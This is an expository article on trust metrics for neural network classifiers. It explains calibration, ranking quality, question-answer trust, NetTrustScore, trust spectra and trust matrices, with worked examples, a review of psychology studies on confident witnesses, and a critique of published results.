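# Quantitative trust metrics for deep neural networks: trust matrices, conditional trust densities and where trust breaks down

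## What it means to measure trust in a neural network

A trust metric for a neural network is a number, or a set of numbers, that measures how far people can rely on the network's answers. A neural network is a program whose output depends on very many adjustable values, called weights. Developers train the network by running it on many examples with known answers and adjusting the weights until its outputs fit those answers. A deep network passes its input through many layers of weights. Most trust metrics concern classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed list of categories, such as the objects in a photograph or the possible diagnoses from a scan.

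A classifier gives each answer a confidence, a number between 0 and 1. This number is often a poor guide to whether the answer can be relied on, and trust metrics were developed to address this problem. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposes ignoring the confidence and comparing each input with labelled examples. *How Much Can We Really Trust You?* (Wong, Wang and Hryniowski, 2020) combines the confidence with a record of which answers were right. Other researchers borrowed from subjective logic, a calculus of belief and uncertainty.

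### A small image classifier

Imagine a network that sorts photographs into three classes: cat, dog and rabbit. For each photograph its last layer computes one raw score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into positive numbers that sum to one:

p(class i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the logits for one photograph are 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for rabbit. Their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 23.80. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The network's answer is "cat", the class with the largest share, with a confidence of 0.844.

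These softmax shares have the form of probabilities, but the formula doesn't ensure that they match the real chances. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) warns that they need not match, and that networks often tend to be overconfident.

A tester measures how good the network is by running it on a test set, a collection of labelled photographs that the network was not trained on. Each label is the correct answer, which the literature on trust metrics calls the oracle answer. The tester might use 100 photographs and count the results in a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each oracle answer and a column for each answer the network gave.

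| Oracle answer | Given "cat" | Given "dog" | Given "rabbit" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat (50 photographs) | 45 | 4 | 1 |
| Dog (30) | 6 | 22 | 2 |
| Rabbit (20) | 3 | 2 | 15 |

The 82 correct answers are on the diagonal, so the accuracy is 82%. The other cells show the errors, and the most common error is classifying a dog as a cat. But the table doesn't record the model's confidence. A dog classified as a cat adds one to the same cell whether the confidence is 0.45 or 0.99, although a user who sees the confidence would probably double-check the first answer and act on the second.

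### Calibration and ranking quality

Confidence can be useful in two ways, and a network can have either without the other.

The first is calibration, the agreement between confidence and frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Formally, a network is perfectly calibrated if

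P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

No finite test set can establish this for every p, so testers sort the answers into bins by confidence and measure the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and is zero at best.

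The other useful property is ranking quality: right answers should have higher confidence than wrong ones, regardless of the exact confidence values. It is usually measured by the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. For every possible cut-off, this curve plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

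Here are three invented networks, each of which answered 20 test photographs and got 15 right.

| Network | Right answers | Wrong answers | ECE | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 15 at confidence 0.75 | 5 at 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 15 at 0.99 | 5 at 0.90 | 0.23 | 1 |
| C | 9 at 0.9 and 6 at 0.6 | 1 at 0.9 and 4 at 0.6 | 0 | 0.70 |

Network A is perfectly calibrated, since three quarters of its answers at 0.75 are right, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Network B's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly but is badly calibrated. Nine in ten of its answers at 0.90 should be right, but all five are wrong. Network C also has no calibration error, and its confidence carries some information. Of the 75 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer has the higher confidence in 36, the two tie in 33, and the wrong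 answer has the higher confidence in 6. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (36 + 16.5) / 75 = 0.70.

The difference matters when someone uses confidence to decide which answers to accept. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studies networks that abstain when their confidence is below a cut-off, and compares them with an ideal ordering in which every right answer ranks above every wrong one. Network B achieves this ordering, and a cut-off of 0.95 accepts 15 answers, all of them right. For network C, a cut-off of 0.8 accepts ten answers, nine of them right, whereas all ten would be right under the ideal ordering. No cut-off helps with network A.

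Improving calibration therefore also need not improve the ranking. Temperature scaling, the best-known calibration method, divides all logits by one constant before the softmax. With two classes, this changes the confidences but not their order. With more classes it can reorder some, though Rabanser and Papernot find that such rescaling rarely changes the order much. Calibration methods that act during training can make the ranking much worse. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.908, while label smoothing, a popular calibration method that trains towards targets slightly below full certainty, gave 0.819. They argue that such methods bring average confidence closer to accuracy but make right and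 wrong answers harder to separate.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for language models, where the correlation between ECE and AUC is generally low and in some cases close to zero.

Calibration differs between older and newer neural networks. In 2017 Guo and colleagues compared a small five-layer network of 1998 design with a 110-layer one of 2016 design. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the new one was more accurate but far too confident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that even newer image classifiers are underconfident on familiar kinds of images, so the long-standard description of neural networks as overconfident no longer holds across the board. One of these classifiers, ConvNeXt, reached 86.2% accuracy on the large ImageNet benchmark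 with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer reached 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016. On heavily corrupted images, however, temperature scaling could make calibration worse, as it did for EVA, another new network.

Which of the two properties a user needs depends on the use. Vashistha and Farahi (2024), in *U-Trustworthy Models*, argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthiness in a large class of yes-or-no decisions, those where the best policy is to act whenever the score exceeds some cut-off. They prove that any classifier that ranks cases in the order of their true probabilities can achieve the best possible result there, however wrong its numbers. In their simulations a calibrated classifier with a poor ranking did consistently worse than a miscalibrated one with a good ranking. (Their AUC compares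 positive cases with negative ones, cats with non-cats, say. It can differ from the AUC above, because a score of 0.02 for "cat" on a photograph of a dog is a low score and also a confident right answer.)

Calibration is still useful despite the theorem, because it lets the user calculate the right cut-off from how bad each kind of error is. If missing a dog is four times as bad as a false alarm, the user should act whenever the probability of "dog" exceeds 0.2. With a miscalibrated network, the user must find the cut-off by testing values on labelled cases. Vashistha and Farahi also exclude tasks that call for an unbiased estimate of risk, and their theorems cover only two classes.

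### Trust and trustworthiness

All of these quantities describe the network, whereas trust in the ordinary sense describes the person who trusts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* calls trust an attitude and trustworthiness a property, and notes that people rarely trust anyone completely. Trust usually takes the form "A trusts B to do X". Someone may trust a plumber to fix the boiler but not to prepare a tax return. Many philosophers would add that relying on a machine is not trust in the full sense, since a broken alarm clock can disappoint its owner but cannot betray anyone.

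Engineers who study how people work with machines use the word more freely. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent (human or machine) will help someone reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. They treat reliance as the behaviour that may follow from trust, and argue that trust should match the machine's real capability. One of their examples of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew trusted a malfunctioning navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and then ran aground. They also describe the opposite failure, in which paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

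"Calibration" can mean the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy, or the match between a person's trust and a machine's capability. Even if a network's confidence agrees perfectly with its accuracy, a user who never looks at the confidence may still trust the network too much or too little.

Most trust metrics leave out the person doing the trusting. Vashistha and Farahi explicitly replace "A trusts B to do X" with "B is trustworthy to do X", and acknowledge that gaining users' trust takes further work. This simplification makes measurement possible, but X must still be specified. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue that any discussion of trust in an AI system should state X explicitly, as a "contract" that the user expects the system to keep.

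Even when the contract is simply "the answers will be right", accuracy alone does not establish whether a user can trust a network. Jacovi and colleagues imagine two networks that each get half of a set of yes-or-no questions right. One answers at random. The other is right more often on some recognisable kinds of case and wrong more often on the rest. A user who knows this pattern can predict when the second network is likely to be right, and so has grounds to rely on it for those cases. On this account, trust in correctness depends on whether the user can tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Ranking quality measures something close to this, but a single average does not show which answers to rely on.

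### Three questions behind one word

Trust metrics fill in X differently, and they also differ in when they can be computed.

Suppose the classifier called a test photograph "cat" with confidence 0.844, but the correct label is "dog". Question-answer trust, the basic score of Wong and colleagues, measures how good that answer was, given the correct label. The score is high for confident right answers and hesitant wrong ones, and low for confident wrong ones.

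A user with a new, unlabelled photograph must decide whether to accept the network's answer before anyone knows if it is right. Question-answer trust cannot be calculated at that point, because its formula depends on whether the answer is right. The user can instead consult the network's raw confidence or the nearest-neighbour trust score of Jiang and colleagues, which compares the input's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions* (Ghobrial, Hond and colleagues, 2023) presents a score based on whether expected features are present. For example, a detection of a person scores higher if separate detectors find a face, a palm or legs in the same place.

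A buyer choosing between two networks wants to know how reliable each one is overall. Accuracy, ECE and AUC are relevant here, as is NetTrustScore, which averages question-answer trust over a whole test set. The trust spectrum breaks that average down by class, and the trust matrix breaks it down by pairs of the network's answer and the oracle's answer. Proposals based on subjective logic describe the whole network and also assign trust probabilities to its individual predictions.

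*Where Does Trust Break Down?* (Hryniowski, Wang and Wong, 2020) divides methods for measuring trust into those that rate a single answer and those that rate a whole network. This division is useful, but it puts question-answer trust and the nearest-neighbour trust score in the same group, even though only the nearest-neighbour score is available when a decision is made.

The names give little help. One further proposal, in *Trust in AI* (2022), is a "contractual trustworthiness score", defined as a subjective likelihood that a model will succeed on a stated contract. In the literature "trust score" or something very like it can therefore mean any of the following:

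| Name | What it rates | Needs the right answer to the case it rates? | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question-answer trust (Wong and colleagues) | One past answer | Yes | 0 to 1 |
| NetTrustScore (Wong and colleagues) | A whole network on a test set | Yes, for every test case | 0 to 1 |
| Trust score (Jiang and colleagues) | One new answer | No, but it needs other labelled examples | A ratio of distances, 0 upwards |
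| Trustworthiness score (Ghobrial and colleagues) | One new detection | No | A weighted sum of overlap areas |
| Contractual trustworthiness score (*Trust in AI*) | A model under a stated contract | Depends on the evidence used | A subjective likelihood |

The scales do not convert into one another. A nearest-neighbour trust score of 2 means that the nearest rival class is twice as far from the input as the predicted class, whereas a NetTrustScore cannot exceed 1. Researchers also disagree about which quantities should be called trust. Ghobrial and colleagues argue that Jiang and colleagues' nearest-neighbour score measures trust but not trustworthiness, which they argue requires features that a person can point to in the prediction itself.

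## Scoring one answer, one class and the whole network

Wong and colleagues derive their scores from a thought experiment in which an oracle, who knows all the correct answers, questions an actor and observes how confident the actor is about each reply. They assume that we trust the actor less when the actor is more confident about a wrong answer or less confident about a right one.

They also want scores that are easy to compute and interpret, so that operators can recompute them regularly and notice when changes in the data have made a network unreliable. Each recomputation needs fresh test cases with known answers. To support their two assumptions, they cite three papers by the psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and others on how people judge confident sources.

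### How people judge confident sources

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, studied how an error affects a courtroom witness's credibility. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes their two experiments. In one, 48 students each read one of four versions of a court transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or uncertain, and in half the versions the witness got the time of a campus theft wrong by an hour and a half. Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when there was no error, but less credible when the witness made the error. In the other, 103 participants compared two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. They found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both had been wrong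 about what they were doing earlier that day, and then they found the unconfident witness more credible.

In *The Social Consequences of Self Knowledge* (2011), Tenney explains this pattern as a presumption of calibration. People assume a confident source has reason to be confident, then drop the assumption once they have evidence about how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained which of two witnesses people believed, and concluded that credibility depends on whether a witness was justified in believing what they said. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, repeated one of these experiments online with 108 participants. Two witnesses identified the same man as a passenger in a car, one confidently and one hesitantly. Participants then learned that the identification was wrong,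 and later that the passenger had an identical twin who was also friends with the driver. In a new experiment with 109 other participants, the identification was right, but camera footage showed that the witnesses could not have seen the passenger's face. The table gives the average credibility ratings on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Witness | At first | After learning whether the witness was right | After learning how good the evidence was |
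| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident, wrong, good evidence | 4.38 | 2.67 | 4.07 |
| Hesitant, wrong, good evidence | 3.79 | 4.10 | 3.94 |
| Confident, right, weak evidence | 4.42 | 4.79 | 3.43 |
| Hesitant, right, weak evidence | 4.03 | 4.10 | 3.94 |

When participants had to choose one witness to believe, 63% chose the confident one at first, 22% after the error came out, and 63% after they heard about the twin. The share who chose the confident witness who was right only by luck fell from 74% to 49%.

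The third paper, *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), found that people often don't punish overconfidence. In its first experiment, 444 participants chose a partner for a task of guessing emotions from photographs of faces. One candidate was confident and the other cautious. Some participants read what the candidates wrote about their own performance in a practice round. Others saw only a video in which the candidates talked about their background, one sprawling and speaking firmly, the other hunched and timid. About 68% of each group preferred the confident candidate. Everyone then learned that both candidates had scored below average. After that, 60% of those who had read the written claims chose the cautious candidate, while 67% of those who had seen the video still chose the confident one.

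The result held up in a replication with 201 participants, in a version with 311 participants and women as the candidates, and in a laboratory version where 256 students met the candidates in person or read their statements. Tenney and colleagues attribute it to plausible deniability, since a firm voice doesn't commit anyone to a claim that could turn out false. To test this, they showed participants identical videos of candidates using a tablet, telling some that the candidates were taking the emotion test and others that they were rating products. After learning that both candidates had done poorly on the test, 63% of the product-rating group still preferred the confident candidate. The preference disappeared in the emotion-test group, where 53% chose the cautious one.

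### Do these findings support a score for networks?

A network's confidence is a number attached to one answer, which can turn out to be wrong. This makes it more like a written claim than a firm voice, and the studies found that people punished overconfidence in written claims. The studies therefore reasonably support the assumption about confident wrong answers, as a description of how people react.

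The assumption about hesitant right answers has weaker support. Wong and colleagues cite the 2019 finding that people rated cautious candidates below confident ones, but people gave those ratings before they knew the results, and neither candidate turned out to have done well. The closest test is the experiment by Pozzi and Mazzarella in which both witnesses were right. Participants rated the confident witness above the hesitant one, 4.79 against 4.10, which fits the assumption. But the hesitant witness also scored 4.10 in the experiment where the identification was wrong, so being right seems to have made little difference to a hesitant witness's rating.

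People also considered whether the source had good evidence. Wong and colleagues' scores leave this out, because they depend only on the network's confidence and whether its answer was right. A network that confidently misreads a misleading photograph is much like the witness who saw the twin, and one that recognises a cow only because of the grass around it is like the witness who guessed correctly.

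A more basic difficulty is that these experiments measure how people come to trust a source, and people can get this wrong. Participants forgave overconfidence expressed through posture, which it would make no sense to build into a metric. The reaction also isn't universal. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that adults discredited badly calibrated informants but children aged five and six did not. A single confident error is also weak evidence against a source, because even a perfectly calibrated network is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with confidence 0.9.

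The psychology makes the two assumptions plausible, but the formula still has to specify how much a confident error counts against a network and how a low-confidence right answer compares with a low-confidence wrong one.

### Question-answer trust

Let x be a question (a photograph, say), y the network's answer, z the oracle answer and C the network's confidence in y. The question-answer trust is

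Q = C^α if y = z (the answer is right)

Q = (1 − C)^β if y ≠ z (the answer is wrong)

With both exponents set to 1, as in all of Wong and colleagues' experiments, a correct answer's score is the network's confidence in it, and a wrong answer's score is one minus that confidence. If the network classifies a photograph as "cat" with confidence 0.844, the score is 0.844 if the label is "cat" and 0.156 if it is "dog". Since C and 1 − C lie between 0 and 1, an exponent above 1 lowers the score and an exponent below 1 raises it.

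| Answer | Confidence | α = 1, β = 1 | α = 1, β = 2 | α = 2, β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Right | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Right | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Wrong | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Wrong | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Wrong | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Oddly, a wrong answer at confidence 0.01 scores 0.99 in the table, while a right answer at 0.60 scores only 0.60. The two assumptions allow this because they compare right answers only with other right answers, and wrong answers only with other wrong answers. With both exponents at 1, a right answer scores higher than a wrong answer of the same confidence only if that confidence is above 0.5. At confidence 0.30, for example, a right answer scores 0.30 and a wrong one scores 0.70. If a tester corrected a photograph's label and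 this made an answer with confidence below 0.5 right instead of wrong, the network's score would go down.

The confidence in the chosen answer is the largest softmax share, so with K classes it is at least 1/K. The cat, dog and rabbit classifier can't go below 1/3, so its wrong answers never score more than 0.67. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so confidence can be as low as 0.001. A useless network that spreads its confidence almost evenly over 1,000 equally common classes is right about once in a thousand answers, yet its average question-answer trust is about 0.998. A network that is always right, and always with confidence 0.60, averages 0.60.

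Wong and colleagues describe the formula as a measure of how well placed the network's confidence is. By that standard, it is fair for a single wrong answer given at a confidence of 0.01 to score well, because a user who sees the confidence would probably ignore the answer and come to no harm. A high score therefore doesn't show that the network is useful, and anyone who reports it should report the accuracy next to it.

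Setting the exponent β to 2 helps somewhat, because it lowers the confidence at which right and wrong answers score the same from 0.5 to 0.38. But the wrong answer at confidence 0.01 still scores 0.98.

Wong and colleagues suggest a larger β for another reason. In clinical decision support, where a wrong recommendation can harm a patient, they would raise it to penalise overconfidence more heavily. The effect is not quite the intended one. Going from β = 1 to β = 2 lowers the score of a wrong answer by

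(1 − C) − (1 − C)² = C(1 − C).

Raising β from 1 to 2 lowers a wrong answer's score most at C = 0.5, where the score drops by 0.25. At C = 0.99 it drops by less than 0.01, because it was already close to zero. So a larger β mainly penalises half-confident errors. It also makes the most confident errors harder to tell apart. The difference between a wrong answer at 0.90 and one at 0.99 is 0.09 with β = 1 and about 0.01 with β = 2. Since no score can go below zero, one wrong answer among n can't lower the average by more than 1/n, however high its confidence.

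### Trust density and trust spectrum

A tester who has the question-answer trust of every test photograph can look at one class at a time. The trust density of a class is the distribution of these scores. With a finite number of photographs, the tester has to estimate it, and Wong and colleagues use a kernel estimate. They place a small bell curve (a Gaussian) at each score and average the curves:

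f(q) = (1 / Nh) Σᵢ φ((q − Qᵢ) / h)

Here N is the number of scores Qᵢ, φ is the standard bell curve and h is the bandwidth, which sets the width of each bell. They set h = 0.5 / √N, which gives 0.1 for 25 photographs and 0.05 for 100. If part of a bell extends below 0 or above 1, the ends of the scale, they reflect that part back inside.

A narrow bandwidth can turn a chance cluster of a few photographs into a peak in the curve, while a wide one can merge two real groups. Textbook rules for smooth, single-peaked data usually make the bandwidth h shrink more slowly, in proportion to N to the power −1/5, so these curves are likely to be somewhat bumpy.

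The trust spectrum replaces each density with its average. For class z with N_z photographs, the trust spectrum coefficient is

T(z) = (1 / N_z) Σ Q, summed over the photographs of class z.

The coefficient for a class is an average, so a network's coefficient for "hammer" is 0.5 whether it scores 0.5 on all ten hammers in a test set or 0.95 on five and 0.05 on the other five. The density distinguishes the two cases, but it doesn't show which scores come from right answers. A score of 0.7 can be a right answer at confidence 0.7 or a wrong one at 0.3. Conditional trust densities were introduced to separate right answers from wrong ones.

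The papers are inconsistent about which photographs belong to a class. Wong and colleagues define the trust density over all questions to which the network gave a particular answer, but they label the class with z, their symbol for the oracle answer. Hryniowski and colleagues also define the density by the network's answer, but their plot for "monitor" groups photographs by the oracle answer, so the wrong answers in it are monitors that the network classified as something else.

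The choice changes the results. If every right answer about the 100 photographs of cats, dogs and rabbits in the earlier confusion matrix had confidence 0.9 and every wrong one 0.6, the right answers would score 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.4.

| Class | Photographs, by oracle answer | Coefficient | Photographs, by given answer | Coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 50 | 0.850 | 54 | 0.817 |
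| Dog | 30 | 0.767 | 28 | 0.793 |
| Rabbit | 20 | 0.775 | 18 | 0.817 |

Grouping the scores by oracle answer makes the network seem much better with cats than with rabbits. Grouping them by given answer makes the two classes tie, because the network often answers "cat" when the animal is something else. A developer who wants to know which animals the network handles badly needs the grouping by oracle answer, while a user who sees the answer "cat" and doesn't know what the animal is needs the grouping by given answer. The oracle grouping fits the notation of both papers better, and it is the one to assume where they don't specify.

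### NetTrustScore

NetTrustScore averages the trust spectrum over all classes, weighting each class by how often it occurs. If the weights are the class frequencies in the test set, N_z / N, the class sizes cancel:

The network's trust score T is the average of the class scores, weighted by each class's share of the test set, N_z / N. This equals the mean of the answer scores Q over the whole test set: T = Σ_z (N_z / N) × (1 / N_z) Σ Q = (1 / N) Σ Q.

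NetTrustScore is then the average question-answer trust of all the answers, regardless of how the tester grouped them. Both groupings in the example above give 0.81. With equal weights for the three classes, they would give 0.797 and 0.809.

With α = β = 1, the average splits into a part from right answers and a part from wrong ones. Let a be the accuracy, c_R the mean confidence when the network is right and c_W the mean confidence when it is wrong. Then

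T = a × c_R + (1 − a) × (1 − c_W).

So three familiar numbers determine NetTrustScore completely. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers, Wong and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.756 and mean confidences of 0.887 when right and 0.565 when wrong. The formula gives

0.756 × 0.887 + 0.244 × 0.435 = 0.671 + 0.106 = 0.777,

which matches the published 0.776 up to rounding.

Hryniowski and colleagues report the average separately for right and wrong answers and call it the conditional NetTrustScore. ResNet-50 scores 0.887 for right answers and 0.435 for wrong ones, while MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, scores 0.845 and 0.507. These are the same mean confidences as before, with those for wrong answers subtracted from one.

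### Four networks on 2,500 photographs

Wong and colleagues tested four image classifiers on 2,500 photographs from ImageNet. ResNet-50 was designed mainly for accuracy, and the other three for small size and efficiency. All four designs date from 2015 to 2018, so the results apply to that generation of networks.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | NetTrustScore |
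| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNet-V1 | 3.26 | 64.5% | 0.839 | 0.515 | 0.713 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 1.32 | 66.1% | 0.839 | 0.502 | 0.723 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 2.29 | 68.7% | 0.845 | 0.493 | 0.739 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.65 | 75.6% | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.776 |

NetTrustScore ranks the networks in the same order as accuracy does. All four are much less confident when they are wrong than when they are right. MobileNet-V2 has the largest gap, 0.352, and is the only one whose mean confidence when wrong is below 0.5. Wong and colleagues single it out for avoiding both overconfidence and excessive caution despite its small size.

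ResNet-50 beats MobileNet-V2 by 6.9 percentage points in accuracy but by only 0.037 in NetTrustScore. Wong and colleagues attribute this to ResNet-50's greater confidence in its errors, which partly explains it. If ResNet-50 had been only as confident in its errors as MobileNet-V2 was, at 0.493, its NetTrustScore would have been 0.794 and its lead 0.055. That is still less than the 0.069 difference in accuracy, because wrong answers score so highly. MobileNet-V2's errors score 0.507 on average and its right answers 0.845, so turning an average error into an average right answer adds 0.338 to the total score but 1 to the count of right answers.

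This also weakens their conclusion that the small networks are nearly as trustworthy as ResNet-50. MobileNet-V1 trails ResNet-50 by 11 percentage points in accuracy and by 0.063 in NetTrustScore. The gap in NetTrustScore is smaller largely because the score compresses differences in accuracy, so it isn't evidence that MobileNet-V1's answers are almost as safe to use.

ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2 are about equally overconfident, as measured by how far mean confidence exceeds accuracy over all answers. ResNet-50 has a mean confidence of 0.808 and an accuracy of 0.756, an excess of 0.052. MobileNet-V2 has a mean confidence of 0.735 and an accuracy of 0.687, an excess of 0.048. ResNet-50 is more confident on average in its errors, but also in its correct answers. The errors aren't directly comparable either, since the two networks did not fail on the same set of photographs. ResNet-50 made about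 610 errors and MobileNet-V2 about 780, so ResNet-50 correctly classified at least 170 of the photographs that MobileNet-V2 got wrong. A fairer test would compare their confidence on the photographs that both got wrong.

The trust spectra show large differences between classes. All four networks score very low on "screen" and "monitor". These words overlap in meaning, and a photograph of a computer on a desk could reasonably have either label, so the low scores may be due as much to the labels as to the networks. The networks differ from each other on other classes. Their coefficients for "pop bottle" range from 0.56 to 0.66, and they differ most on "hammer".

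Wong and colleagues then look at the trust densities of these classes. For "hammer", ResNet-50's scores are mostly high. MobileNet-V2 and ShuffleNet-V2 have almost the same coefficient but very different densities. MobileNet-V2's scores gather at the two extremes, while ShuffleNet-V2 has many in the middle and a moderate number higher up. This is the paper's clearest example of why the average is not enough. A developer might inspect the photographs behind MobileNet-V2's low scores, since these scores indicate confident errors or very hesitant right answers.

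ResNet-50 has the highest NetTrustScore of the four networks, but its trust density for "screen" has two peaks, one at very low trust. Wong and colleagues recommend checking what the photographs in the low peak have in common. This is a sensible use of the method, because the good overall score hid a group of badly handled cases.

For "teapot", all four networks do well. Wong and colleagues observe that the networks with less spread in their scores have higher peaks near the top of the scale and higher averages, and take this as further evidence that the networks are trustworthy. But we should expect some pattern like this on any scale with a maximum of 1, because an average can be close to 1 only if nearly all the scores are, which makes their spread small.

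### How much could be chance?

Wong and colleagues give no error margins for any of these numbers. A different sample of 2,500 photographs would have given somewhat different scores, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off they could be. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the chance that their average differs from the true average by t or more is at most 2 exp(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% and solving for t gives

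t = √(ln 40 / 2n),

which is 0.027 for n = 2,500. ResNet-50's NetTrustScore of 0.776 therefore comes with a margin of 0.027 either way. ShuffleNet-V2 leads MobileNet-V1 by only 0.010, a lead that Wong and colleagues call noticeable, and MobileNet-V2 leads ShuffleNet-V2 by 0.016. Both leads are smaller than the margin on a single score.

Hoeffding's inequality gives wide margins because it allows for the largest possible spread in the scores, and the usual normal approximation gives narrower ones. Scores between 0 and 1 with average m can't have a variance above m(1 − m), so the 95% margin for ResNet-50 is at most about 0.016. The margin for the difference between ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2 is at most about 0.024, as long as photographs that are hard for one network don't tend to be easy for the other. ResNet-50's lead of 0.037 is therefore probably real. The same reasoning supports the finding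 that MobileNet-V2 is less confident when wrong, since the difference is 0.072 and the margin is at most about 0.053.

The two smaller leads could also be real. All four networks were tested on the same photographs, so a tester can subtract one network's score from the other's on each photograph and calculate the margin from those differences. This margin could be well below 0.024 if mostly the same photographs are hard for both networks. Calculating it requires the individual scores, not just the published averages.

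The results for single classes are much less certain. ImageNet's standard validation set has 50 photographs per class, which gives a Hoeffding margin of 0.19. Even if the scores in a class have a standard deviation of only 0.3, the normal approximation gives a margin of 0.08 for each network, which is most of the range from 0.56 to 0.66 on "pop bottle". Picking out classes after seeing the results makes this worse, because among many classes, the one where the networks differ most is likely to be one where chance widened the difference. The advantage of ResNet-50 on "hammer" would therefore probably shrink on new photographs.

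## The trust matrix and conditional trust densities

The trust matrix of Hryniowski and colleagues scores every pair of given answer and oracle answer, so it can show which mistakes are responsible for a network's poor result on a class. The trust spectrum can show that a network does badly on photographs of dogs, but not whether it confidently calls dogs cats or recognises most dogs with low confidence. The trust matrix separates these cases.

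### What each cell measures

The trust matrix has the same layout as a confusion matrix. As The Next Web's *These new metrics help grade AI models’ trustworthiness* (2020) explains, brighter squares mean higher trust. A confusion matrix counts the questions in each cell, whereas a trust matrix averages their question-answer trust. If n(y, z) questions have the oracle answer z and the network answered y, the cell is

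M(y, z) = (1 / n(y, z)) Σ Q, summed over those questions.

With both exponents set to 1, each diagonal cell is the network's mean confidence when it is right about that cell's class. Each off-diagonal cell is one minus the network's mean confidence when it makes that cell's mistake.

Hryniowski and colleagues' formula for a cell takes the expectation over all questions rather than only those in the cell. Taken literally, this would multiply each cell's average by the cell's frequency, so a mistake that occurred once in 2,500 questions could never score above 0.0004. But their matrices contain bright cells off the diagonal, so they must have averaged within each cell.

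The cat, dog and rabbit classifier shows how a trust matrix differs from a confusion matrix. Here are its counts again, with an invented mean confidence for each cell.

| Oracle answer | Given "cat" | Given "dog" | Given "rabbit" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 45 at 0.90 | 4 at 0.55 | 1 at 0.95 |
| Dog | 6 at 0.70 | 22 at 0.85 | 2 at 0.50 |
| Rabbit | 3 at 0.60 | 2 at 0.45 | 15 at 0.80 |

The trust matrix keeps the diagonal confidences, subtracts the others from one and drops the counts.

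| Oracle answer | Given "cat" | Given "dog" | Given "rabbit" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Rabbit | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The most prominent error in the confusion matrix is labeling a dog as a cat, which happened six times, while the most prominent error in the trust matrix is labeling a cat as a rabbit, which happened once.

Calculating the class scores from the trust matrix requires the counts for each cell. The unweighted average of the "cat" row is 0.47, but the trust spectrum coefficient for cats is 0.85, because 45 of the 50 photographs are in the first cell. The matrix also doesn't show accuracy. A network that made each of these mistakes more often, with the same mean confidence in every cell, would have the same trust matrix.

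### Confident and hesitant errors in two networks

Hryniowski and colleagues computed trust matrices for ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2, two of the image classifiers from the companion paper. They drew attention to these errors:

| Network's answer | Oracle answer | Trust | Kind of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Street sign | Switch | Low | Confident |
| Table lamp | Cellphone | Low | Confident |
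| Laptop | Water bottle | High | Hesitant |
| Rocking chair | Acoustic guitar | High | Hesitant |

A user who checks only low-confidence answers will miss the confident errors. Hryniowski and colleagues therefore treat low-trust cells as the places where a developer needs to improve the network. Wong and colleagues suggest either improving the network on low-trust classes or not using it for them. A single low-trust cell is harder to avoid, because a user who sees the answer "street sign" doesn't know that the object is really a switch. The user could double-check every "street sign" answer, however confident, or avoid using the network where switches are common.

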